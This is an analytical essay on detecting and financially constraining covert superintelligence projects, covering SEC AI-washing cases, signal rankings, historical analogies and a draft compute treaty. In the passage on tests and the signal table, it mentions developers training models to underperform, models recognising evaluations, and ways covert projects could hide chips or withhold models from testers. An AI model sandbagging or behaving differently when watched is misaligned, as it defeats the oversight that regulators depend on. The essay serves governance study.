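The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, calls exaggeration of this kind "AI washing". In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had claimed for four years to use its clients' data to make its AI better at picking investments, although it had no such system. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid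 $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

The case of Nate, a shopping app, is useful to anyone who has to inspect an AI company. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million and told investors that the app used AI to complete purchases on any retail website. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with fraud, announcing the case in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed the real rate and told employees that the figures were a trade secret.

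Nate's investors asked the right question before they paid. *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) reports the SEC's allegations that Nate's founder, Saniger, claimed success rates of 93% to 97% and had engineers process orders by hand during demonstrations. Nate had also bought real AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, so an investor who checked the staff list would have found a real team. Saniger has pleaded not guilty. In June, Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) described his case as the first over AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

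The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two concerned trading schemes whose AI allegedly did not exist. The third was against GenesisAI, a startup that had told small investors it wanted to lay a foundation for AGI. Its pitch advertised a former dean of engineering at MIT and several Harvard and MIT professors among its investors and advisers. But the company was building an online marketplace where businesses could buy access to other companies' models.

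GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people. According to the SEC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief* (2026), it forecast $250 million in revenue for 2024 but earned about $40,000, mostly from an email tool. The "partnerships" it advertised were non-binding memoranda. Over five years it paid at least $780,000 to X, Google and Meta for advertising. Its founder agreed to pay about $109,000 without admitting the allegations (SEC, *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili*, 2026).

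The SEC challenged the company's claims about revenue, valuation and customers, which investigators could check against contracts and accounts, but not its talk of AGI. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) points out that companies may pursue ambitious plans that never make a profit, so long as they do not mislead investors about the risks. Fraud law therefore makes it riskier to lie about how well a product works, but adds little risk to announcing a distant aim. Enforcement is also slow. A news report exposed Nate in June 2022, and the charges came nearly three years later.

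The SEC is now turning to the finances of companies whose AI is real. National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026) advises companies to explain deals in which a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that then buys the chipmaker's chips. An authority should ask for the same explanation. A deal like Nvidia's investment in SSI gives the developer both a large funding round and a large supply of chips, and officials might count these as two separate signs of a credible effort even though one investor's decision produced both.

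### Ranking the signs

The table lists the main signs from the easiest to fake to the hardest.

| Sign | Who can observe it | How to fake it | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aims | Anyone | Announce them | Describe the work as something else |
| Star researchers | Colleagues and readers of their papers | List them as advisers | Employ them secretly and stop publishing |
| Hiring | Job sites, tax offices, rival employers | Advertise jobs that do not exist | Recruit privately or through contractors |
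| Chips and power contracts | Suppliers, landlords, electricity companies | Announce non-binding deals | Use small sites or other companies' names |
| Test results | Whoever runs the test | Have people or a rival's model do the work | Withhold the best model or make it underperform |
| Reproducible methods | Researchers with enough chips to repeat the work | Very difficult once outsiders repeat it | Do not publish |

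A famous researcher's involvement is stronger evidence that a project is credible if he gave something up for it. David Silver left a senior post at Google DeepMind to found Ineffable, whereas a professor who lends his name to a startup's website gives up very little. Someone with good alternatives would give up a lot by spending years on a project he knew was only hype. But he may be sincerely wrong about his method, and investors may pay him well in the meantime.

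Staff numbers are a poor guide to a laboratory's prospects. Reflection AI has grown from about 60 people to 230 in a year, according to FutureSearch, while SSI has about 50. Only two of SSI's staff are publicly known to have held senior posts at the three leading laboratories. Yet FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier first.

Job advertisements are more useful for exposing a company that has done nothing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) describes a system that compares companies' claims with their patents, vacancies and research spending. One manufacturer reported that AI was inspecting products on all 12 of its production lines, but its own video showed a person checking the parts by hand. It had applied for no AI patents in two years and was advertising no AI jobs. A software company that made similar claims had applied for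 14 AI patents in a year and more than quadrupled its AI job postings. The system classed the manufacturer's claims as AI washing and cleared the software company. However, companies that knew about such a system could post a few vacancies to make their claims look credible.

Chips are harder to fake, if officials check bills and meter readings rather than press releases. Reflection pays $150 million a month for computing, and a company with nothing to run would be unlikely to keep paying that for long. A rich but incompetent company could still pass this test. An authority might reasonably watch such a company anyway, because chips are used to build AI as well as being a sign of a credible project, and the company could hire better researchers or sell the chips to someone who has them.

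A shortage of chips is weaker evidence that a project is harmless. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The total computing was around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could finish in about three days at the speed assumed earlier. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to build a frontier system would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster.

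Tests come closest to measuring what officials want to know, but the tester has to control the conditions. Nate's demonstrations impressed investors because the company ran them itself. A startup could also pass every customer's question to a rival's model and return the answer as its own. To rule this out, an inspector would set unpublished problems and run the model on a machine with no outside connection. A good result under those conditions would be very hard to fake, but a developer could easily fake a bad one by submitting an older model or training a strong one to do badly. Scher adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and he concludes that results can justify further investigation but are not conclusive.

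The strongest evidence that a project is credible is a method that independent researchers can repeat. It is also the evidence an authority is least likely to get, because companies protect their best methods as trade secrets. Asking for it would also be awkward, because officials would be requesting instructions for building something they want nobody to build. They could limit the risk by having a few cleared experts repeat the work on a small scale, but that would not show whether the method works on a large scale.

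### Huemul and Aum Shinrikyo

Argentina once paid for a project that had most of the expensive signs of a credible effort but produced no result. In the late 1940s Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist, told President Juan Perón that he could produce cheap, unlimited energy from nuclear fusion, which no country then thought feasible. Perón had little contact with Argentina's own scientists. According to *The rise of the Argentine Nuclear Program* (Rodríguez, 2023), Perón gave Richter a huge laboratory on Huemul Island and the authority to act in the president's name. *Proyecto Huemul*, published by the international fusion project ITER, puts the cost at close to €250 million in today's money. Builders put up a 40-foot-high concrete bunker for the reactor.

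In February 1951 Richter reported success based on Geiger counter readings. The next month Perón told the world's press that Argentina had achieved "the controlled liberation of atomic energy", and he promised to sell it in half-litre bottles, like milk. Foreign scientists doubted the claim from the start. Richter had kept local physicists out of the project, and he refused to repeat the experiment. Perón eventually sent a scientific commission to the island, which found that Richter had misread his results and that his apparatus had never been nearly hot enough for fusion. The government closed the laboratory in November 1952. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) passed on an unconfirmed report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs.

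Richter had state funding, imported equipment and a large staff, all of it real. These signs misled people because Perón, not Richter, paid for them. A signal separates serious projects from empty ones only if the person who would be lying pays for it. A founder who spends investors' money is in much the same position as Richter, so a funding round is only as reliable a sign as the investors' judgment of the work. The test that exposed Richter, near the bottom of the table, would have cost little to apply at the beginning.

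Nobody has settled whether Richter was lying. ITER quotes the physicist Juan Roederer, who found it hard to say whether Richter was "a clever impostor or a scientific nut". Under a law against attempts, a sincere Richter could have been guilty even though his method could not work. His claim also led the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to think about how to hold hot gas in a magnetic field. Spitzer's work began serious fusion research in the United States, and by autumn 1953 he had a machine ready for experiments. A false announcement of superintelligence could likewise push a capable rival into starting, so an authority would have reason to expose hype quickly, even when the project itself was harmless.

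Aum Shinrikyo shows why a project should not be dismissed just because it has failed before. This Japanese religious group, led by Shoko Asahara, was very wealthy, had thousands of followers and wanted to kill on a large scale. In 1990 its members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin from vehicles around Tokyo, with no known casualties. In 1993 they pumped anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in the city. Neighbours complained about the smell, but no one is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later identified the bacteria as a strain used to vaccinate animals.

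The group's chemists had meanwhile learned to make sarin, a nerve agent, though anyone who had followed these efforts might have written the group off. Members released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. These attacks still fell far short of the group's plan to make sarin by the tonne, in a plant that never reached full production. The subway attackers used an impure batch and released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips.

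Both programmes had the same leader, money and intent, so the police could not have used these to tell which one would work. An expert who visited the biological laboratory would have correctly judged that its work would fail, but would have underestimated the danger from the group. An authority would therefore have to consider every route open to an organisation. A company whose own approach to superintelligence has failed could switch to a published method or buy a stolen model. It could also produce a dangerous hacking tool while falling well short of superintelligence.

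The best warning about Aum Shinrikyo's sarin program was chemical evidence near its compound, which AI research does not leave. Residents reported foul fumes in July 1994, and by the end of the year police had found residue from sarin production in the soil. They did not raid the compound until two days after the subway attack.

### How a ban reverses the incentives

A company can now say it is building superintelligence and raise money on that claim with little legal risk, so weak projects tend to overstate what they are doing. After a ban, prosecutors could use the same claim as evidence. An empty project might pass an inspection because inspectors would find nothing, but a credible one would not. The strongest projects would therefore have the most reason to keep quiet or to describe their work as something more ordinary.

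Some people would still boast publicly. Scher expects that a few researchers would publish forbidden work or organise events out of conviction. Swindlers might look for backers who wanted a secret laboratory, and a government might claim a breakthrough for prestige, as Perón did. An authority that followed up public boasts would spend much of its time on these people, few of whom would be close to succeeding.

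Researchers who stop publishing may be working on a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission. He concluded that physicists there were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A ban on AI research would make this clue much less useful, because law-abiding researchers would also stop publishing. Officials would do better to look for well-known specialists with no visible new job.

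They would also have to rank the signs differently after a ban, when signs that are hard to hide become more useful than signs that are hard to fake. Reproducible methods would fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom, since nobody running a covert project would publish them. Test results would lose much of their value because a developer could withhold its best model from testers. Large clusters of chips would move to the top. Scher considers data centres and chips the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

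Researchers would be the next best thing to watch, at least for a while. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI, few enough for an authority to know most of them by name. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, a covert project could manage with chips, a copy of a capable model, and hardly any of those researchers.

Secrecy would also slow a project down, because it could not advertise jobs, raise money openly or ask outside experts for help. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban could therefore reduce research substantially even if the authority found nobody. The remaining effort would come disproportionately from governments and people willing to risk prison, who would be the hardest to find.

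### Companies that have already promised superintelligence

SSI and Ineffable have said publicly that they intend to build superintelligence, and investors have given them billions of dollars. If a ban passed, officials could argue that any company in this position either meant what it said, and so had the aim that the law now forbids, or misled its investors.

Companies could defend themselves in several ways. The US Constitution does not let Congress punish people for acts that were lawful at the time, so a promise made before the ban could only be used as evidence of what the company did afterwards. Its founder could truthfully reply that he had meant the promise but had since stopped the work, though he would then have to tell his investors, who might want their money back. He could also say that by "superintelligence" he had meant something the law does not cover.

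Fraud law also allows for optimism. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Courts also tend to disregard vague boasts on the ground that no reasonable investor would rely on them. A slogan about superintelligence for everyone might count as a vague boast, but a claim that a working prototype already exists would not.

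The two accusations also weaken each other in court. If a jury thought a founder was equally likely to have been sincere or bluffing, it would have to acquit him of both attempting superintelligence and defrauding investors, because criminal guilt requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the government only has to show that its account is more likely true than not. The SEC doesn't always have to prove a lie, and against GenesisAI it alleged only negligence. If a founder told the AI authority that his promises were just marketing, that statement could provide much of the evidence the SEC needed against him.

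The dilemma would probably be most useful for making companies commit to a position. Officials could require executives to state under oath whether they were still pursuing superintelligence, and to send the same statement to their investors. An executive who renounced the aim and then continued the work would risk prosecution for the false statement as well as for the work. Lying would then be riskier than posting a slogan on a website is now, though the requirement would not expose a determined liar.

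### A screening calculation

Even good tests produce many false alarms when few of the projects are credible. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose 1,000 organisations claim to be seeking AGI and 10 of them are credible. Officials start by looking for large funding rounds, a test that catches 90% of the credible projects and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- credible projects flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
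- other projects flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

Only about 15% of the flagged organisations are credible, although the test sounds accurate. If officials closed every flagged organisation, they would close more than five harmless ones for each dangerous one.

They then apply a second test to the flagged projects. This test correctly flags 90% of the credible projects and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, which leaves 9 × 0.90 = 8.1 credible projects and 49.5 × 0.02 ≈ 1 other. Almost nine in ten of the projects still flagged are therefore credible. Likelihood ratios give the same answer. The odds that a project is credible start at 1 to 99. The funding test multiplies them by 18 and the second test by 45 (0.90 ÷ 0.02), which raises them to about 8 to 1.

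This improvement depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an empty project that passes one is no more likely than other empty projects to pass the next. A chip test is not independent of a funding test, because companies buy chips with the money they have raised. If officials used chips as the follow-up test, perhaps half of the wrongly flagged organisations would pass because they are rich. That would leave about 8 credible projects and 25 others, and the chip test's likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 1.8.

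| Rule for flagging | Credible projects flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding test only | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Both tests, independent | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Both tests, half of the false flags pass | 8 | 25 | 25% |
| Either test, independent | 10 | 68 | 13% |

Star researchers and power contracts have the same weakness as evidence that chips do, because one large funding round can pay for all of them. Officials who counted each as independent confirmation would become far too confident, as intelligence agencies did about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. A controlled test of the company's model would be more informative, since money alone does not produce a good result. So would a report from an employee who had seen the work rather than just read about the funding.

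Requiring both signs also misses more of the dangerous projects, about two of the ten instead of one. An authority that feared extinction might prefer the last rule in the table, which flags an organisation that shows either sign. That rule would catch nearly all ten, but the authority would also have to investigate 68 harmless organisations.

All these figures depend on the credible projects being among those that say they want AGI. After a ban, hardly anyone would say so, and officials would have to search every organisation able to do the work. If there were 100,000 of these and still only 10 credible projects, the funding test would wrongly flag about 5,000 organisations, and an independent follow-up test would still leave about 100 of them flagged alongside 8 credible projects. The credible projects would also try to avoid detection. If that cut each test's chance of detecting a credible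 project from 90% to 50%, the two tests together would find only two or three of the ten.

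## Cutting off the money

A credible project has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so an authority might stop it by blocking its payments. States have tried this against weapons programmes for about two decades, and since 2025 the United States has restricted its investors' dealings with Chinese AI companies.

### How states block weapons money

The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that also works against money laundering. It adopted its current recommendations in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Recommendation 7 covers proliferation finance, the funding of WMD. It is narrower than Resolution 1540 because it applies only to people and organisations that the UN Security Council has listed by name.

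Suppose a trading company buys pumps for North Korea's nuclear programme. CFATF's *Recommendation 7*, published by FATF's Caribbean partner body, sets out what should happen:

1. A government with reasonable grounds for suspicion proposes the company's name to a Security Council committee. The committee can list anyone who works on the programme, supports it, or acts for or belongs to someone already on the list.
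2. Governments send the name to banks immediately. Anyone holding the company's money must freeze it without delay and without warning, and nobody may give the company more.
3. Banks report what they have frozen and any payments the company attempted. Governments punish those who ignore the rules.
4. The company can ask to come off the list. A business that merely has a similar name must have a quick way to recover its money.

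To find the company's accounts, banks have to identify whoever opens an account and whoever ultimately owns the business, and compare the names with the list. They also report suspicious payments to the government. Warning signs include shell companies and customers who log in from somewhere other than their stated location.

The United States also keeps its own list. President George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13382* (Federal Register, 2005) allowed officials to freeze the American assets of foreigners who had "engaged, or attempted to engage" in activities that contribute to the spread of WMD or risk doing so. Officials can then list anyone who gave, or tried to give, those foreigners financial, technological or other support. The order requires no advance notice because the owners could move their money instantly. According to OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, anyone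 holding frozen property must report it within ten days, and a deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Officials can freeze assets much more quickly than they can prosecute, because they do not have to convince a jury. They can also act on a risk before anyone has built anything. An authority trying to stop an unfinished AI project would want the same powers, but it would also freeze the assets of some harmless companies.

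### How well these controls work

Most countries apply the UN sanctions poorly. FATF (2025) reported that only 16% of the countries assessed had shown high or substantial effectiveness at enforcing them. This figure doesn't measure how much the sanctions slow down weapons programmes, but a weapons buyer needs only one country with careless banks to get around them.

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and North Korea has carried out five more tests since. It trades through intermediaries, conceals who owns its front companies, earns money from IT workers abroad, and steals cryptocurrency. In March 2024 the UN panel of experts that monitored the sanctions said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks over seven years, worth about $3 billion. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal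 the same month. FATF also attributes to North Korea the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1.5 billion would pay for 13 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. But North Korea would struggle to find anyone willing to rent it the chips, so controlling suppliers might stop such a project after controlling money had failed.

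Financial pressure has sometimes hurt North Korea. In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The Macau authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money, and banks elsewhere dropped North Korean customers because they feared losing access to dollars. The US could therefore apply financial pressure well beyond its own territory. But North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb the following year, and in 2007 Washington helped it recover the money in order to keep disarmament talks going. Sanctions clearly did not stop the nuclear programme, though nobody can say how much faster it would have advanced without them.

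### American limits on investment in Chinese AI

The closest existing control on AI funding is the Outbound Investment Security Program, which the US Treasury has run since 2 January 2025. It requires American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, to report some investments in Chinese companies and bans them from making others. The table lists the computing thresholds given in Mondaq's *At Long Last, Final Rule For Outbound Investment Regulations Published* (2024) and adds the cost of a run at $2 per chip-hour.

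| Computing used to train the AI system | Cost of the run | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ operations | $110,000 | Report the investment |
| Over 10²⁴, mainly on biological data | $1.1 million | Do not invest |
| Over 10²⁵ operations | $11 million | Do not invest |

Investors are also prohibited from funding a company whose AI is meant for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, no matter how little computing it took, according to Pillsbury's *prohibited and notifiable transactions*.

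The Treasury received about 100 reports in the first 21 months (National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026)). In spring 2025 it reportedly questioned the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark about leading a $75 million funding round for Manus AI, then based in Beijing (Torres Trade Law's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started; Treasury Contacting U.S. Investors* (2025)).

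The first penalty came much later. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) describes a $200,000 fine for Amidi, an American company whose Chinese fund had put $92,478 into a Shanghai robotics firm. The investment seems to have been legal, but Amidi had not reported it. The Treasury discovered the deal through its own monitoring, so it can detect even a small investment, although a single penalty gives little idea of how many deals it has missed.

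Congress put the programme into statute with the COINS Act of 18 December 2025. The act authorised up to $150 million to run the programme, but the Treasury was requesting less than $10 million and seven new staff at the time, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to abolish the computing thresholds and forbid covered investments in any Chinese company that develops any AI system. It explained that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would count as a developer, and a maker of driverless cars or factory robots could too. The rule would also cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The Treasury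 is accepting comments until 7 December, and the statute calls for final rules by 13 March 2027. The old thresholds apply until new rules take effect.

The proposal keeps the exception for publicly traded shares, so an American could still buy stock in a large Chinese technology company. K&L Gates expects the ban to fall most heavily on private and venture investments (*US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions*, 2026). Chinese developers can also use Chinese money, as DeepSeek did.

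The Treasury dropped thresholds after using them for less than two years. It can apply such a broad rule because the businesses that lose funding are foreign. A similar domestic rule would cut off investment in much of the American software industry, so an authority enforcing a ban on superintelligence would still need a way to identify the dangerous projects.

### Applying the tools to AI developers

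**A ban on funding listed projects.** The outbound programme has no public list of forbidden companies. National Law Review's *An Outbound Hole in Your Compliance Manual Can Be Costly* (2026) points out that investors must therefore investigate each company themselves. The Treasury has raised the possibility of a public database but has no current plans to publish one. A list would be much easier for investors and banks to follow, but it would offer no protection against projects that officials had not found. An authority could publish a list and also punish investors who knew, or had good reason to know, that an unlisted company was breaking the ban.

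Congress would need to pass a new law before the president could add American laboratories to the weapons list. Executive Order 13382 lets officials list only foreigners as proliferators, although they can list Americans as supporters. The emergency powers law that authorizes the order also requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. Even with a new law, courts might insist on more safeguards for domestic companies. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of a charity in Oregon.

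A freeze would also harm the landlords, chipmakers and employees to whom a large AI company owes money, and any customers who depend on its products. The UN's older rules on Iran allowed a sanctioned company to make some payments under existing contracts unrelated to prohibited goods or services. A similar exception for AI could let the company pay wages and rent but not pay for training a new model.

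**Investor liability.** Venture firms already face heavy penalties for taking a sanctioned person's money. In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco firm that invests in AI, about $216 million for its dealings with the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov (Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025)). An AI ban would also have to make firms liable for investing in restricted projects.

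Fines alone might not deter investors in superintelligence. Under the Treasury's proposal, the maximum civil penalty is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a laboratory and expects a 5% chance of getting $1 billion back. The expected return is $50 million, so even an investor certain to pay the maximum fine of $20 million would expect a $20 million profit (50 − 10 − 20). The Treasury could also force the investor to sell, which would remove the chance of a large gain if officials acted early enough. The proposed rules contain no criminal penalties, but a ban on superintelligence would probably need them.

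ControlAI's draft of the UK bill would treat an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for someone else's offence as having committed it too. A venture capitalist who led a laboratory's funding round and sat on its board could therefore face a life sentence. It is much less clear whether the rule would cover someone who owned 1% of the shares and never attended a meeting. The rule applies only to individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge the venture capital fund itself under the main offence.

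An authority could require listed companies to report in their securities filings how much compute they own, the size of their largest training run, and what they spend on frontier research. These companies already publish audited accounts, and their executives can go to prison for false statements in them. But many of the laboratories that would concern the authority are private. When an American startup sells shares privately, it usually files a short notice that gives the amount raised but contains almost nothing about its research. The authority would therefore need to extend the requirement to private companies above a certain size.

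**Conditions on cloud and chip credit.** Chipmakers and cloud companies sometimes supply computing on credit or in return for shares. An authority could require these contracts to limit what the customer may train, let the supplier measure the customer's computing use, and end the service if officials order it. The supplier is much better placed than a bank to notice a violation. A bank sees a $1.1 million payment to a cloud company, which could be for almost anything, while the cloud company can see that 1,000 H100 chips have run together for 23 days, long enough to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's proposed treaty.

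The UK draft gives compute suppliers duties much like those of banks. Besides keeping the customer records already described, designated suppliers would have to tell the Home Secretary their total capacity and how much of it goes to each large customer. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report any customer it knew or suspected of using its compute for an offence. The Home Secretary would publish guidance on what should arouse suspicion. A supplier that failed to meet these duties would face a civil penalty, and anyone who gave false information to conceal something could go to prison for two years. The draft puts no equivalent duties on banks or investors. It also relies on suppliers to report their own customers, which creates a conflict of interest when a cloud company owns part of the laboratory that rents its chips.

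**Screening of foreign investment.** CFIUS, a U.S. interagency committee, can block foreign investments that threaten national security. Congress strengthened the committee's powers over critical technologies in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. But CFIUS considers whether a foreigner should own part of an American company, and an American could usually buy the same shares. An authority enforcing an AI ban would have to consider whether the company should receive the money from anyone. The authority could still use the committee's experience of tracing ownership through chains of funds.

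### Four projects

The table applies three of these tools to four invented projects.

| Project | Ban on new investment | Asset freeze | Reports from compute suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-funded startup | Stops it when its savings run out | Stops it quickly if it rents chips | Likely to reveal a large rental |
| Listed company using its profits | Little effect | Effective, but very costly to others | Little effect if it owns its chips |
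| State programme | No effect | Affects only foreign purchases | No effect on state-owned chips |
| Small group with $3,000 | No effect | Useful only once someone finds it | Unlikely to notice |

Suppose the startup has $300 million in the bank and spends $25 million a month. Under a ban on new investment, it could still work for a year and, at $2 per chip-hour, afford two training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Freezing its accounts would be far more effective, because the startup could no longer pay its cloud provider or its staff.

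A startup that already owned its chips would be harder to stop. Electricity for 20,000 H100s costs around $1.6 million a month at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a four-month run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $6.5 million, compared with $111 million on rented chips. A wealthy supporter could secretly pay that bill. Officials would have to cut off the money before the startup bought its chips, or seize the chips.

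A listed company does not need its investors' permission to train a model. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). A $111 million training run is less than a thousandth of that. An authority could in theory freeze Alphabet's accounts, but few governments would risk harming pension funds and the millions of businesses that use its services.

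Even so, the largest companies no longer pay for everything out of profits. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of future commitments by those two companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and it includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Lenders and landlords could refuse to finance new data centres for a company that was breaking the law. That would slow its expansion but not affect the chips it already had. Its directors' fear of prison would be more likely to stop such a company than a lack of money.

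Taxes fund a state programme, and its government can order its own banks to ignore a foreign sanctions list. Such a list can include a state body, as Executive Order 13382 did with the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, but the freeze affects only property within American reach. Being listed could still make foreign chips slower and more expensive to buy. That would matter to a country that could not make its own, but it would have little effect on a state with its own chip factories and data centres.

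The small group could use its $3,000 to rent eight H100s for about eight days and run 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. That is less than a thirtieth of the lowest threshold in the American investment rules. American banks generally do not have to report suspicious payments below $5,000, and lowering that figure would overwhelm officials with reports about ordinary purchases. The group could not train a frontier system, but the evidence Scher cites on small experiments suggests the group could still find a better training method for a richer project to use.

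Financial controls therefore work best against startups and are almost useless against states and small groups. They have some influence over listed companies, mainly when those companies borrow to expand.

### When the money moves abroad

If one country bans its investors from funding superintelligence, laboratories can move to another country and raise money there. Founders and researchers can take their knowledge with them, and a foreign government may welcome the move. The country with the ban would then lose much of its influence over the work without making anyone safer.

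Under the UK draft, nobody commits an offence solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a London fund could probably back a laboratory in a country without a ban. A prosecutor might argue that the fund had facilitated superintelligence by approving the investment in London, but the draft does not settle the point. The American outbound rules are stricter, because they apply to American citizens wherever they live and cover foreign funds that American companies control. They still cannot stop a Saudi or Singaporean investor from taking an American's place. According to Skadden, the European Union only began considering its own programme in 2025.

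The usual reply is that most investors and researchers obey the law, so making the work a crime would shrink it far more than the number of prosecutions suggests. Scher's speculative estimate that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level rests on this reasoning. He expects researchers to leave because of the stigma and the risk of prison, and investors to withdraw because of the legal and financial risk. A pension fund has no reason to put its members' savings into a company that cannot sell its product openly or list its shares. The investor in the earlier example would also have less reason to risk a fine, because the chance of collecting the $1 billion would be much lower.

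Scher's estimate depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban. It also assumes an international agreement under which every member prohibits the research, so it does not answer the objection that if only one country banned it, investors could still profit legally elsewhere. The United States could extend its reach by threatening to cut foreign banks off from the dollar, as it did with a small bank in Macau, but China and other large economies would be much harder to intimidate. Even with an agreement, the members would have to enforce it much better than most countries enforce WMD sanctions.

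If progress were proportional to effort, cutting effort to 1–10% of its level before the ban would stretch one year's work over 10 to 100 years. But a small share of a very large budget can still pay for a dangerous project. If the world spent $100 billion a year on frontier research before the ban, $1 billion to $10 billion a year would remain. A single project with that budget could pay for 9 to 90 training runs a year, each using 10²⁶ operations. The delay would be much longer if the remaining effort were scattered among small groups than if one government controlled most of it.

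## Inspecting declared projects and finding hidden ones

Since cutting off money would not stop every project, an authority would also have to monitor the chips and the people who use them. At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips, install cameras and ask what each machine is doing, and they learn something even if the owner refuses. Officials have to find a covert project before they can inspect it, and if a search turns up nothing, they cannot tell whether no project exists or they missed it.

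Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into preventing misuse at monitored sites, ensuring that new chips go to such sites, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most focused on the monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if dangerous AI comes to need less computing, because small sites would be hard to distinguish from the many ordinary buildings around them. The other two tasks are less vulnerable to this change because, in the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site and governments could halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only technical feasibility, so law, cost and politics could defeat an agreement sooner.

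### MIRI's draft agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For models that existed before the agreement, many of which are already public, the treaty bans further training above 10²³ operations. MIRI's team would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

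A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

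The draft also limits chips. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The cap makes a banned run outside the monitored sites extremely slow. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips do 8 × 10¹⁵, and the times are:

- for 10²² operations, 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks
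- for 10²⁴ operations, 125 million seconds, or about four years

MIRI gives times half as long, about a week and two years, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

Better algorithms would shorten these times. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then two years from now, 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about five months. This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips.

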